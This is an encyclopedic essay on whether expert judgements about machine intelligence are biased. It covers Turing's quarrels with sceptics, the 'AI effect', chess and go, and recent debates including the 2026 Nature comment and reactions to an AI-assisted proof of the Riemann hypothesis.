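# Bias in expert judgements about whether machines are intelligent

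## What is being judged, by whom, and what bias means

Researchers have argued about whether machines can be intelligent since they first tried to build such machines. When the field took shape in the 1950s, John McCarthy wanted to call it "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing", which leaves the question open, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review). McCarthy's name won, but the argument continued, and experts now also attribute one another's verdicts to bias. They accuse some colleagues of denying intelligence to machines because they think too highly of human beings, and others of granting it too readily because they have staked careers or money on the machines.

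On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's large language model (a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text, produces text and can act through software). *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far above the human level, was arriving. Wang's former colleague Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence.

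Wang has a product to sell, but academics were divided over the same proof. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) titled his piece *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* to mock "stochastic parrots", a label critics coined in 2021 for programs that string words together without understanding them, but he did not call Claude intelligent. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant human-like general intelligence had arrived. It reminded him of 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by brute force and not much else followed.

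### What machines could do in December 2026

By early December 2026 the strongest AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and finishing many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by no more than roughly √n. Alpöge and Claude's proof of it fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several separate checkers on the proof within a day and found no errors, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a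 warm-up for the P versus NP problem (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). Outside mathematics, the evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In METR's original plot the horizon doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November and found that abilities were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well on tasks where success is hard to check. According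 to the same article, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Three questions under one word

An expert who calls such a machine intelligent, or refuses to, may have any of three questions in mind: what the machine can do, how it does it, or whether something that does those things in that way should be called intelligent. Marcus's column is a useful example because he answers all three in it.

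Marcus argues that Claude could not have found the proof without Alpöge. He adds that the work relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and that medicine and business have no equivalent. These are claims about ability, and more evidence could settle them. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account at length. It partly supports Marcus, because Alpöge had set out to combine two quite different ideas and steered the work to the right setting. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for Anthropic, which gives him reasons to put it that way, but he is also the person best placed to know.

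The comparison with Deep Blue is about how the machine reached its results. The evidence on this is thin, because outsiders have mostly seen only finished proofs. Two readers of the proofs that OpenAI released in bulk in October had very different impressions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, saw "some alien craziness" in its solution, in messages that Aaronson (2026) published in *Shtetl-Optimized*. Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his own in two solutions to widely separated problems, and called them "deeply creative". Neither description sounds much like exhaustive search, but many different processes can produce an odd or elegant proof.

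Two experts could agree on everything Claude can do and every step by which it does it, and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent, because intelligence is what philosophers call a "thick" concept. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) explains that such a concept both describes a thing and rates it, as "health" does. The Riemann result set off a similar dispute about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede hold, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof should be something people can share, follow and learn from. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge has published only the computer code, with no explanation in ordinary language. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint would stand even if every line of that code were correct, since it concerns what mathematicians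 ought to want.

Experts often use "intelligence" in two senses without separating them. In the performance sense, it means success at a wide range of tasks, however the machine achieves it, while the process sense requires that the success come from the right kind of inner workings. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare a program that adds by looking up sums in a giant memorised table with one that has learned a general method of addition. The two score the same on a test confined to the table, but only the second can add in the process sense.

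The senses differ less than this suggests. A sum outside its table would expose the first program, and the performance sense already requires success across a wide range of tasks. In practice, experts disagree about which workings count as the right ones. Mitchell stresses that language models lack the bodies, drives of their own and stake in what happens that people have. Millière and Rathkopf require only that a method be general and flexible, even if it is unlike the human one, so a machine could satisfy them without convincing Mitchell. Mitchell also has a practical reason for caring about process. In 2018 researchers described a network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because photographs of the malignant ones more often included a ruler. A doctor who knew about the rulers could predict where the network would fail.

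Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, raises the same difficulties. In its loosest use, the term means a machine with broad cognitive ability comparable to a human's. OpenAI's charter defines it more narrowly as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and separately classified systems as narrow or general. Their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that they chose to grade what a system does, not how it does it. Both definitions are based on performance, but they cover different tasks. DeepMind's levels exclude physical tasks, whereas the "coffee test", usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, is entirely physical and requires a machine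 to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. LeCun's remark about driving has some force under the coffee test and very little under DeepMind's levels. Driverless taxis exist, but engineers built them for that one job, so his complaint has to be about the breadth of a single system. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the whole concept, telling Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

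### Whose judgement counts as expert

An expert on this question is someone whose training bears on it, and that takes in several professions with rather different gaps.

AI researchers know how to build and train a system, what data went into it and how it scores. They know less than outsiders tend to assume about what the trained network has learned, because an automatic procedure sets its billions of internal weights and nobody can tell what the weights mean just by reading them. Their education also includes little about measuring minds. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that they are often "overconfident" on the subject. Mitchell says more specifically that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments, which catch right answers given for the wrong reasons, and that AI researchers have not generally taken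 up the practice.

Those psychologists, and cognitive scientists generally, know how to tell an ability from a test score, but they developed many of their tests on people, and after more than a century they still dispute whether general intelligence in humans is real or a pattern in test results. Linguists can establish with some precision whether a model handles grammar, but linguistics helps less with judging the code and proofs that today's systems also produce. Students of animal behaviour are used to subjects that fail tests for irrelevant reasons. For example, an animal may recognise itself in a mirror but ignore a mark on its face because it doesn't care about the mark. But no animal has been trained on exam answers, as a language model may have been. Philosophers of mind are good at noticing when an argument shifts from one question to another, but they depend on other fields for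 the facts about machines.

Mathematicians such as Sauer and Moshkovitz are very well placed to judge what the machines can do in mathematics, but they have no special authority on whether that amounts to intelligence. The result of any survey of experts will therefore depend a good deal on which of these fields the experts come from.

### Bias, error and motive

A bias is an influence that pushes judgements in one direction regardless of the evidence. Random error scatters them in all directions. METR's figures happen to show the difference well. METR estimates the length of a task by timing skilled people on it, and people vary. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the numbers to allow for that. Uncertainty in the human times widened the margins around the models' horizons by 14 percent. A systematic error, with the timings all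 too long or all too short by the usual gap between one person and another, would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, since an error that stretches all the horizons alike drops out when one compares models. (An error that grew with the difficulty of the task would not drop out, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out.)

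Averaging the opinions of a thousand experts removes most of the random variation but none of the bias they all share. An expert who always sets too high a standard for intelligence may still rank machines correctly and be right about how fast they are improving.

Two biases matter most in judging machines. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human qualities to a non-human system without sufficient evidence. Anthropocentric bias is applying human standards to such a system without a reason to do so. Both definitions follow Millière and Rathkopf, who use "bias" a little more loosely, for any reasoning that lacks adequate justification, including a verdict by coin toss, which favours no side. Either bias can distort the inference from a system's performance on a given test to its competence, meaning what it is able to do.

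Treating a machine like a person sitting an exam can inflate its abilities if it has already seen the answers, or hide them if it lacks instructions that people were given. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Mitchell takes this as a strong sign that the earlier problems were in the training data. Anyone who gave GPT-4 the credit a human programmer would earn for the same score overestimated its intelligence. By contrast, a 2022 comparison underestimated language models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat the models at matching verbs to subjects across several embedded clauses. Lampinen then pointed out, as Millière and Rathkopf recount, that the people had received instructions, training and feedback while the models had received none. When he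 put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Both results could have arisen without anyone wanting them. Testing a model without examples was a methodological habit, and Lampinen could correct for it with a better experiment. Motivated bias, which comes from wanting a conclusion to be true, is harder to correct and much easier to allege. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, accuses doubters of a "neverending shell game" in which they keep "inventing reasons why it doesn't count". Marcus describes enthusiasts as "clinging to the Riemann results like a life raft" after a fall in the stock market. Neither offers much evidence for the motives he describes beyond the opinions he is trying to explain.

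There are three competing accounts of the experts' disagreement about machine intelligence. Some say experts deny that machines are intelligent because they prize human thought or measure everything by it, a view that Chen and colleagues discuss in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. Others say experts grant intelligence too readily, because they want many kinds of mind to count or have a stake in their own machines. Critics of both views reply that even a true charge of bias does not settle whether the machines are intelligent.

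## The view that experts underrate machines because they prize human thought

The mathematician Alan Turing made this accusation in 1948, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The report lists five objections to the idea of an intelligent machine, beginning with an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Turing wrote that intellectual people feel this unwillingness as much as anyone because "they have more to lose". Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, finds the same complaint in Turing's writings, lectures and broadcasts every year from 1947 to 1951.

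### Turing on the intellectuals

The best-known version of this view is in Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that it would be dreadful if machines could think, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He thought this feeling affects most people who consider the matter at all, and he expected it to be strong in intellectuals because "they value the power of thinking more highly than others" and so base their belief in human superiority on it. He declined to refute the objection and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate.

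In one of his two BBC broadcasts of 1951, Turing said that intellectuals would also oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably wrong to worry, since there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Mathematicians who now have to make sense of 17 million lines of computer code are in roughly that position. Turing had been ruder in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, where he divided the people around a computer into "masters", who plan its programs, and "servants", who feed it cards. He expected the computer to take over the work of both, but said the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish".

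Esteem for human thought and fear for one's livelihood are different motives, and a person can have one without the other. A professor with a secure post, for example, may value thought highly without fearing for their job. Turing did not distinguish the two motives, perhaps because the people he had in mind had both.

Gonçalves plausibly identifies those people. In November 1946, after newspapers had begun to write about "electronic brains", the mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree told The Times that computing machines could do only precisely what people instructed them to do. Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, backed him. Darwin wrote that the new machines would imitate only the unconscious, automatic part of the brain and would "in no way replace thought". Gonçalves argues that Turing, who worked for Darwin at the time,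 rejected the idea that machines would displace clerks but never their superiors. On this reading, Turing's remarks about humbled intellectuals were satire aimed at men in powerful positions, not at humanity.

Other scholars have taken the remarks less seriously. Jack Copeland dismissed the 1951 forecasts as "comic-strip stuff", and Diane Proudfoot heard "gentle mockery" with a serious edge. Gonçalves argues more convincingly that Turing meant what he said, since he repeated it so often. But even if he did, he was arguing about his own project and chose whom to mock, so he may have been right about Darwin and Hartree without having learned much about intellectuals in general.

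Later in the 1950 paper, Turing gives a kinder explanation for some of the doubters, one that doesn't depend on pride or fear. He considers critics who grant that machines can do many things but insist they will never do some further thing, such as learn from experience or have a sense of humour. He thinks most of them are generalising from the thousands of machines they have seen, nearly all of them ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose. He compares them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

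### The quarrel with Jefferson

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where Turing moved in 1948, came close to stating the "heads in the sand" objection openly. On 9 June 1949 he argued against the idea of thinking machines in a London lecture, "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He said the concept "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and wears away religious beliefs that have supported good conduct. Gonçalves attributes this to the early Cold War and to Jefferson's conservatism. Jefferson also regarded the mind and brain as a subject for physicians, and thought physicists and mathematicians were trespassing on it. These objections concern what would follow if people believed machines could think, and who has the right to say whether they can, rather than whether they actually can.

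But Jefferson also argued that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. It would have to feel grief when its valves fused and pleasure at its successes, not merely signal them, which he called "an easy contrivance".

Turing replied that nobody could meet Jefferson's standard if it were read strictly. The only way to be certain that another person thinks is to be that person, so we ordinarily adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be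 compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep up such answers.

Current language models can easily hold that conversation, but a follower of Jefferson could still deny that they are intelligent, because Jefferson required the right inner cause as well as good answers. His standard is an extreme case of the process sense of intelligence, and it ties intelligence to consciousness.

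The public argument was more about respectability than sonnets. The day after The Times reported Jefferson's lecture, it printed a reply from Turing, who saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect. He thought the comparison over sonnets a little unfair, because a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. A Benedictine monk wrote in to urge "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing, and the British Medical Journal supposed that he was not entirely serious. Turing and Jefferson met later in 1949 in a discussion at Manchester University. According to the minutes, in the University of Auckland's *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Jefferson conceded that the respiratory system is mechanical, but not that the mind is. They argued again on the radio in January 1952, in a programme that the BBC broadcast twice,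 according to the Turing Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*.

After Turing's death, Jefferson described his own position as "a protest against jumping to conclusions". That description is partly fair, because the Manchester computer of the time had about 20 kilobytes of memory, and anyone could reasonably deny that it could think, whatever their views on religion and the social order. Jefferson is the clearest early case of an expert with a motive for denying machine intelligence, but even in his case it is hard to say how much of his opinion the motive explains.

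### How pride could move the line

Turing expected that building the machines would do more than argument to overcome this sort of resistance. Later writers thought that each success had instead produced a new reason to deny that machines were intelligent.

The psychology they have in mind goes roughly as follows. Someone's sense of worth rests partly on an ability, such as playing chess or proving theorems, which they take to be a mark of intelligence. A machine acquires the ability. They could now think less of themselves, or accept that they share the distinction with a machine, but it is more comfortable to decide that the ability was never what mattered. So their definition of intelligence moves to something the machine still lacks, and when a machine acquires that too, the definition moves again. They need not notice themselves doing it. The threat has to do the work in this account: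 if the same person would have changed the definition on learning the same facts about a machine that threatened nobody, then pride explains nothing. (The psychologists Santoro and Monin have tested a version of the idea in experiments.)

On this view, people stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it, which researchers call the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics would say "but that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025) builds on this passage in *The AI effect today*, adding that the denial always comes after the machine has succeeded. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* popularised a saying of the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said his actual words were that intelligence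 is whatever machines haven't done yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as just computation.

People often quote these remarks together, though they make different points. Hofstadter's version of Tesler's remark may only be about the name of a research field. Programs that read printed text or recognise speech were once central to AI research and are now ordinary engineering, and during the field's lean years researchers sometimes avoided the label because it had a bad name. Neither change has to involve anyone's pride. Tesler's own version is about the concept of intelligence. Brooks attributes the change to understanding, which could affect an onlooker with nothing at stake. Turing had made the same observation in 1948, writing that when we can explain and predict a machine's behaviour, "we have little temptation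 to imagine intelligence". In 1950 he added that when someone describes how a machine might do something, critics tend to find the method "really rather base".

Another explanation, from Krašovec, is that we experience our own intelligence as self-awareness and so find it hard to imagine one without the other. When a machine behaves intelligently, this intuition conflicts with people's certainty that the machine isn't aware, and they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. On this account, they do so to avoid wrongly believing that the machine is conscious, and their belief in human superiority is secondary. The explanation fits some critics well, such as Meredith Broussard, whom Krašovec quotes. She denied that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, was intelligent on the ground that "It has no consciousness."

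The AI effect is weak as a historical claim because a shift in general opinion doesn't show that any individual changed their standard. If one group says in 1960 that chess takes intelligence and another says in 2000 that it doesn't, perhaps nobody has changed their mind. Some people also deny that machines are intelligent before the machines succeed. Jefferson set out his standard in 1949, when machines could do almost nothing, and someone could hold the same standard today without having changed it.

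### Chess

Chess is the usual example, because people had already said that playing it well required thought. Turing's 1948 report used it in an early version of his test. Someone plays against both a human opponent and a "paper machine", a person following written rules by hand, and may find it hard to tell which is which. Turing had tried something similar, and wrote that playing such a machine gave a feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive". In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a machine that played chess skilfully would force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanical or to restrict their concept of thinking further.

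When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, many people took Shannon's second option and narrowed their concept of thinking. The machine could not play checkers, only chess, and it examined about 200 million positions a second. It generated its own possible moves, Kasparov's possible replies, its answers to those and so on, then scored the position at the end of each line with a formula its engineers had tuned. It chose the move that led to the best score if Kasparov replied as well as he could.

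Wounded pride is one explanation of what people then said about chess. Another is that chess had turned out to be a poor test, and a little probability shows how that could happen. How much a win at chess tells us depends on a ratio:

P(wins | intelligent) / P(wins | not intelligent)

Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligent machine would have a 50% chance of becoming chess champion, and that before 1997 people gave an unintelligent one a 1% chance because they could not picture how it would win. A win would then multiply the odds that the machine was intelligent by 50. Once engineers have shown that fast search is enough, an unintelligent machine's chance is also about 50%, so a win is no longer evidence of intelligence. People in this example have changed what they accept as evidence of intelligence, but not what they mean by the word. Describing this as moving the line tends to blur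 the difference.

The calculation assumes that Deep Blue was not intelligent, which is the point in dispute, so anyone who uses it needs a separate reason to believe that. A good reason is that Deep Blue could only play chess, and even the performance sense of intelligence requires more breadth.

Pride in human thought is also an unlikely reason for John McCarthy's criticism of computer chess. McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence and had no wish to belittle machines, complained in *Science* in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had devoted themselves to breeding fruit flies for racing.

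In other cases the two explanations are hard to separate without better evidence than writers on the AI effect have collected. The most useful evidence would be one expert's statements before and after a machine's success, with reasons each time. Hofstadter, who has changed his mind in public, is one of the few experts with such a record. An expert who has learned that a test was poor should be able to say which assumption failed. For chess, it was the assumption that only a general intelligence could win. The expert should also sometimes revise in the machine's favour, for instance by deciding that a task machines still fail was never a fair measure. If every revision goes against the machine, bias becomes the more likely explanation.

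Comparing experts across fields would also help test this view. If pride is responsible, the experts whose own skill a machine has matched should raise their standard for intelligence the most. Mathematicians should now be quicker than biologists to say that proving theorems takes no intelligence. The mathematician Roman Sauer instead praised OpenAI's proofs as creative, but one example doesn't show how mathematicians in general respond.

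Go offers a partial test, because it has far too many possible positions for a program to win by fast search alone. Shortly before 2016, computer scientists thought a program that could beat a top player was at least a decade away, and some people said it would need something like artistic intuition. Then AlphaGo, which had learned from millions of games, beat the champion Lee Sedol. If people had stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence only because computers won it by brute force, they should have kept treating go as one. Krašovec collects evidence that they didn't. The writer James Bridle put go with chess in a "narrow domain of puzzles", and Kate Crawford, a critic of the AI industry, explained AlphaGo's surprising moves as "statistical analysis at scale". Krašovec answers that billions of neurons fired in complex patterns in Lee Sedol's brain during the match, yet it would be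 odd to conclude that his play was just neurochemistry.

That is a good answer to Crawford. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri pointed out that go has fixed rules and a closed environment, and it is a weaker answer to them because AlphaGo was about as narrow as Deep Blue. Also, the people Krašovec quotes as dismissing go after 2016 are not the ones who had praised it before.

The same language model can discuss a sonnet, write software and help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a critic who dismissed Deep Blue because it could only play chess now has to concede something or find another reason. The accusation of bias is strongest here. Marcus compares the Riemann proof with Deep Blue's victory, so he has to show that today's models are less broad than they appear. He tries to do this with his point about Lean and its library.

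### Attachment to one's own methods

An expert can also overrate a theory of how thinking works, especially one drawn from their own experience of thinking. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through trial, error and reward), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers had done this for 70 years by building their knowledge of a problem into their systems in the way they thought their own minds worked. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthroughs came from search and learning, general methods that improved as computers got faster. Sutton's examples include chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, he wrote, researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game took it badly when search-based programs won, objecting that brute force was not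 a general strategy and was not how people played.

Sutton has better evidence than Turing had, because one can check which methods won. However, he chose his own examples, and he grants that building in knowledge works in the short run, so the researchers he criticises were being reasonable when computers were slow. His essay is also about how to build machines, and applying it to judgements of whether they are intelligent requires a further, though plausible, inference. Someone who has spent a career on the theory that intelligence requires explicit rules has a reason to doubt a machine that works without them, and that reason may have more to do with the theory than with any special regard for human beings.

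In their 2023 Noema article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a former research director there, argued that people would come to recognise the leading language models of the day as the first true examples of AGI, much as they now recognise ENIAC, finished in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could follow sequences, loops and conditional instructions, which made it general in a way that earlier calculating machines were not. Later computers improved on its speed and memory but did not have to add generality. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that future AI would likewise improve on the generality that the models already had.

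Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave four reasons why others would not admit this: a healthy scepticism about the ways of measuring AGI, an ideological commitment to other theories or techniques, a devotion to human or biological exceptionalism, and concern about the economic consequences. This list is more careful than the usual accusation. They call the scepticism about measurement healthy, so by their own description it isn't a bias. The commitment to other theories is close to what Sutton described, and only the devotion to exceptionalism is self-regard on behalf of the species. They did not say how many doubters fall under each heading. If most of them simply distrust the tests, pride explains little of the doubt. Both men had also built careers at a company that makes such systems, which gives them an interest in judging machines intelligent.

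### The case in Nature

The most prominent recent statement of the view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. It was written by four academics who worked together at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. They answer yes. Once people clear up some confusions and "avoid anthropocentric biases", they write, it is plain that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They think experts resist this conclusion for conceptual, emotional and practical reasons.

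They think people expect too much of "general" intelligence. Their own definition is breadth across fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, with depth in each. Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, writes that they don't think it requires perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking, or superhuman ability. No person is perfect or can do everything. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks humans are less intelligent because they can't. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and cognitive biases, and we still call them intelligent. Chen says that people in the debate often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

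Chen and colleagues propose levels of evidence instead of a single decisive test, based on how we judge one another. The lowest level is roughly Turing's test and requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in international olympiads, solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make, so failing to reach it can't rule out general intelligence. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have passed the first two levels. Evidence for the lowest level comes from a March 2025 experiment by other researchers at San Diego, in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nine months after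 the comment appeared, looks like evidence at the highest level, at least for Claude and Alpöge as a pair.

Levels of this kind make it harder for critics to change the standard after seeing the results, because they have to say beforehand which level matters and why. But the levels measure performance, so someone who holds the process sense of intelligence may accept every result and still want to know how the machine produced it. Bergen concedes that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

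A common objection to calling language models intelligent is that they have no body. Chen and colleagues argue that this mistakes a product of human evolution for a requirement of intelligence. They point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who came to interact with others almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. His example shows that an intelligent being need not be able to move about. It is weaker against critics who think understanding grows out of bodily experience, because Hawking had an ordinary childhood and was a student before his illness took hold. The critics' requirement of bodily experience may still be anthropocentric, but showing this would take an example of intelligence that developed without it, and the best candidates are language models, whose intelligence is in dispute.

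The practical reasons are commercial. Companies want perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, and industry leaders have tended to define AGI by what would be profitable. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it in terms of "economically valuable work". Chen and colleagues reply that general intelligence might produce speed, efficiency and profit, but that these are not part of what it is. They may well be right, but an investor who insists on a more reliable product is not doing so because they prize human thought.

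The remaining reasons are emotional and repeat Turing's, including his phrase "heads in the sand". Belkin calls the topic emotionally charged "because it challenges human exceptionalism", and compares the present with the times when Copernicus and Darwin upset our idea of our place in nature. Johnson adds fear of social upheaval. The authors recommend responding to these feelings with "compassionate curiosity" rather than evasion.

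Chen and colleagues assert that emotion leads experts to underrate machines, but they do not measure it. To support the claim, they would need to show that experts who doubt machine intelligence feel more threatened than experts who accept it, and that the doubts shrink when the threat does. Their own comment also offers a competing explanation, that some experts confuse AGI with superintelligence. An expert who withholds the word "intelligent" for that reason has made a mistake about a definition, and would make it whether or not they were proud of being human. If this confusion explains many experts' doubts, the emotional explanation applies to fewer of them.

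## The view that experts judge machines by human standards

An expert with no pride in being human can still underrate a machine by using a test that happens to suit people. If a biologist tested bats' hearing with recordings of human speech, the bats would do badly whatever the biologist hoped to find. This account places the bias in the method rather than in the expert's feelings, so other researchers can look for it by changing the method and running the test again.

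### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says, including slips and hesitations. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "knowledge", which might seem to apply only to people. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a competent student who panics in the exam may perform badly.

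Psychologists who test people recognize that someone can score well without having the ability being tested, or score badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models nearly always consider only the first possibility, so they question good scores but take bad ones at face value. This habit probably comes from a reasonable wish to resist exaggerated claims, but it lowers estimates of what models can do, regardless of their actual abilities.

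One form of the mistake, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack that ability, when something else, an auxiliary factor, may have caused the failure. For example, to test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tried both methods, and the models often did better on the second. Answering the question also requires the ability to make explicit judgements about grammar, which a small child who speaks correctly may also lack.

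Too little computation can also hide a model's abilities. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". A researcher who had stopped the model early would have concluded that it lacked common sense.

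The other form, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a successful strategy because humans don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a program that has learned a general method of addition, which they count as competent even if people add differently. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a similar case in a small network that had learned addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It turned the numbers into rotations and combined them with trigonometry, which isn't how people are taught to add, and its method worked on sums that weren't in its training data. The network also illustrates auxiliary oversight. For part of its training, memorised answers interfered with the general method, so it did badly on new sums even though it already had the means to solve them.

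### What happened in animal research

Students of animal behaviour had this argument long before anyone tested a language model. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover this by accident and perfect it over several weeks, but a visitor who saw only the result might have supposed that Tony understood latches.

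People can follow the canon simply because it is sensible, but it guards against only one kind of error. A researcher who always prefers explanations that use lower faculties will seldom overestimate an animal's mind but will sometimes underestimate it. Morgan later added that the rule doesn't exclude a higher faculty where there is independent evidence for it, but readers can easily miss this qualification when people quote the rule alone.

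The primatologist Frans de Waal thought caution about attributing humanlike traits to animals had gone too far. In 1999 he coined the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance the idea that animals share humanlike mental features, whatever their behaviour. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro applies the idea to language models and says de Waal saw anthropodenial as motivated reasoning that protected human exceptionalism. De Waal also argued that when two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that their behaviour has similar causes, so a chimpanzee that consoles another probably does so for reasons similar to ours.

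That argument is much weaker for a language model, which shares no ancestor with us and learned from human writing, so its output could resemble ours for quite different reasons. But Gilestro asks only that behaviour count as evidence of intelligence in a machine, as it does in crows and octopuses. Octopuses support his case because researchers infer their intelligence from their behaviour, even though our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago.

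In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner identified a subtler error, which he called "anthropofabulation". As Millière and Rathkopf summarise it, researchers define a mental ability in human terms and also exaggerate how well humans perform. They then compare a real animal with an idealised person who reasons explicitly and never gets distracted. Researchers can correct for this by testing real people on the same task.

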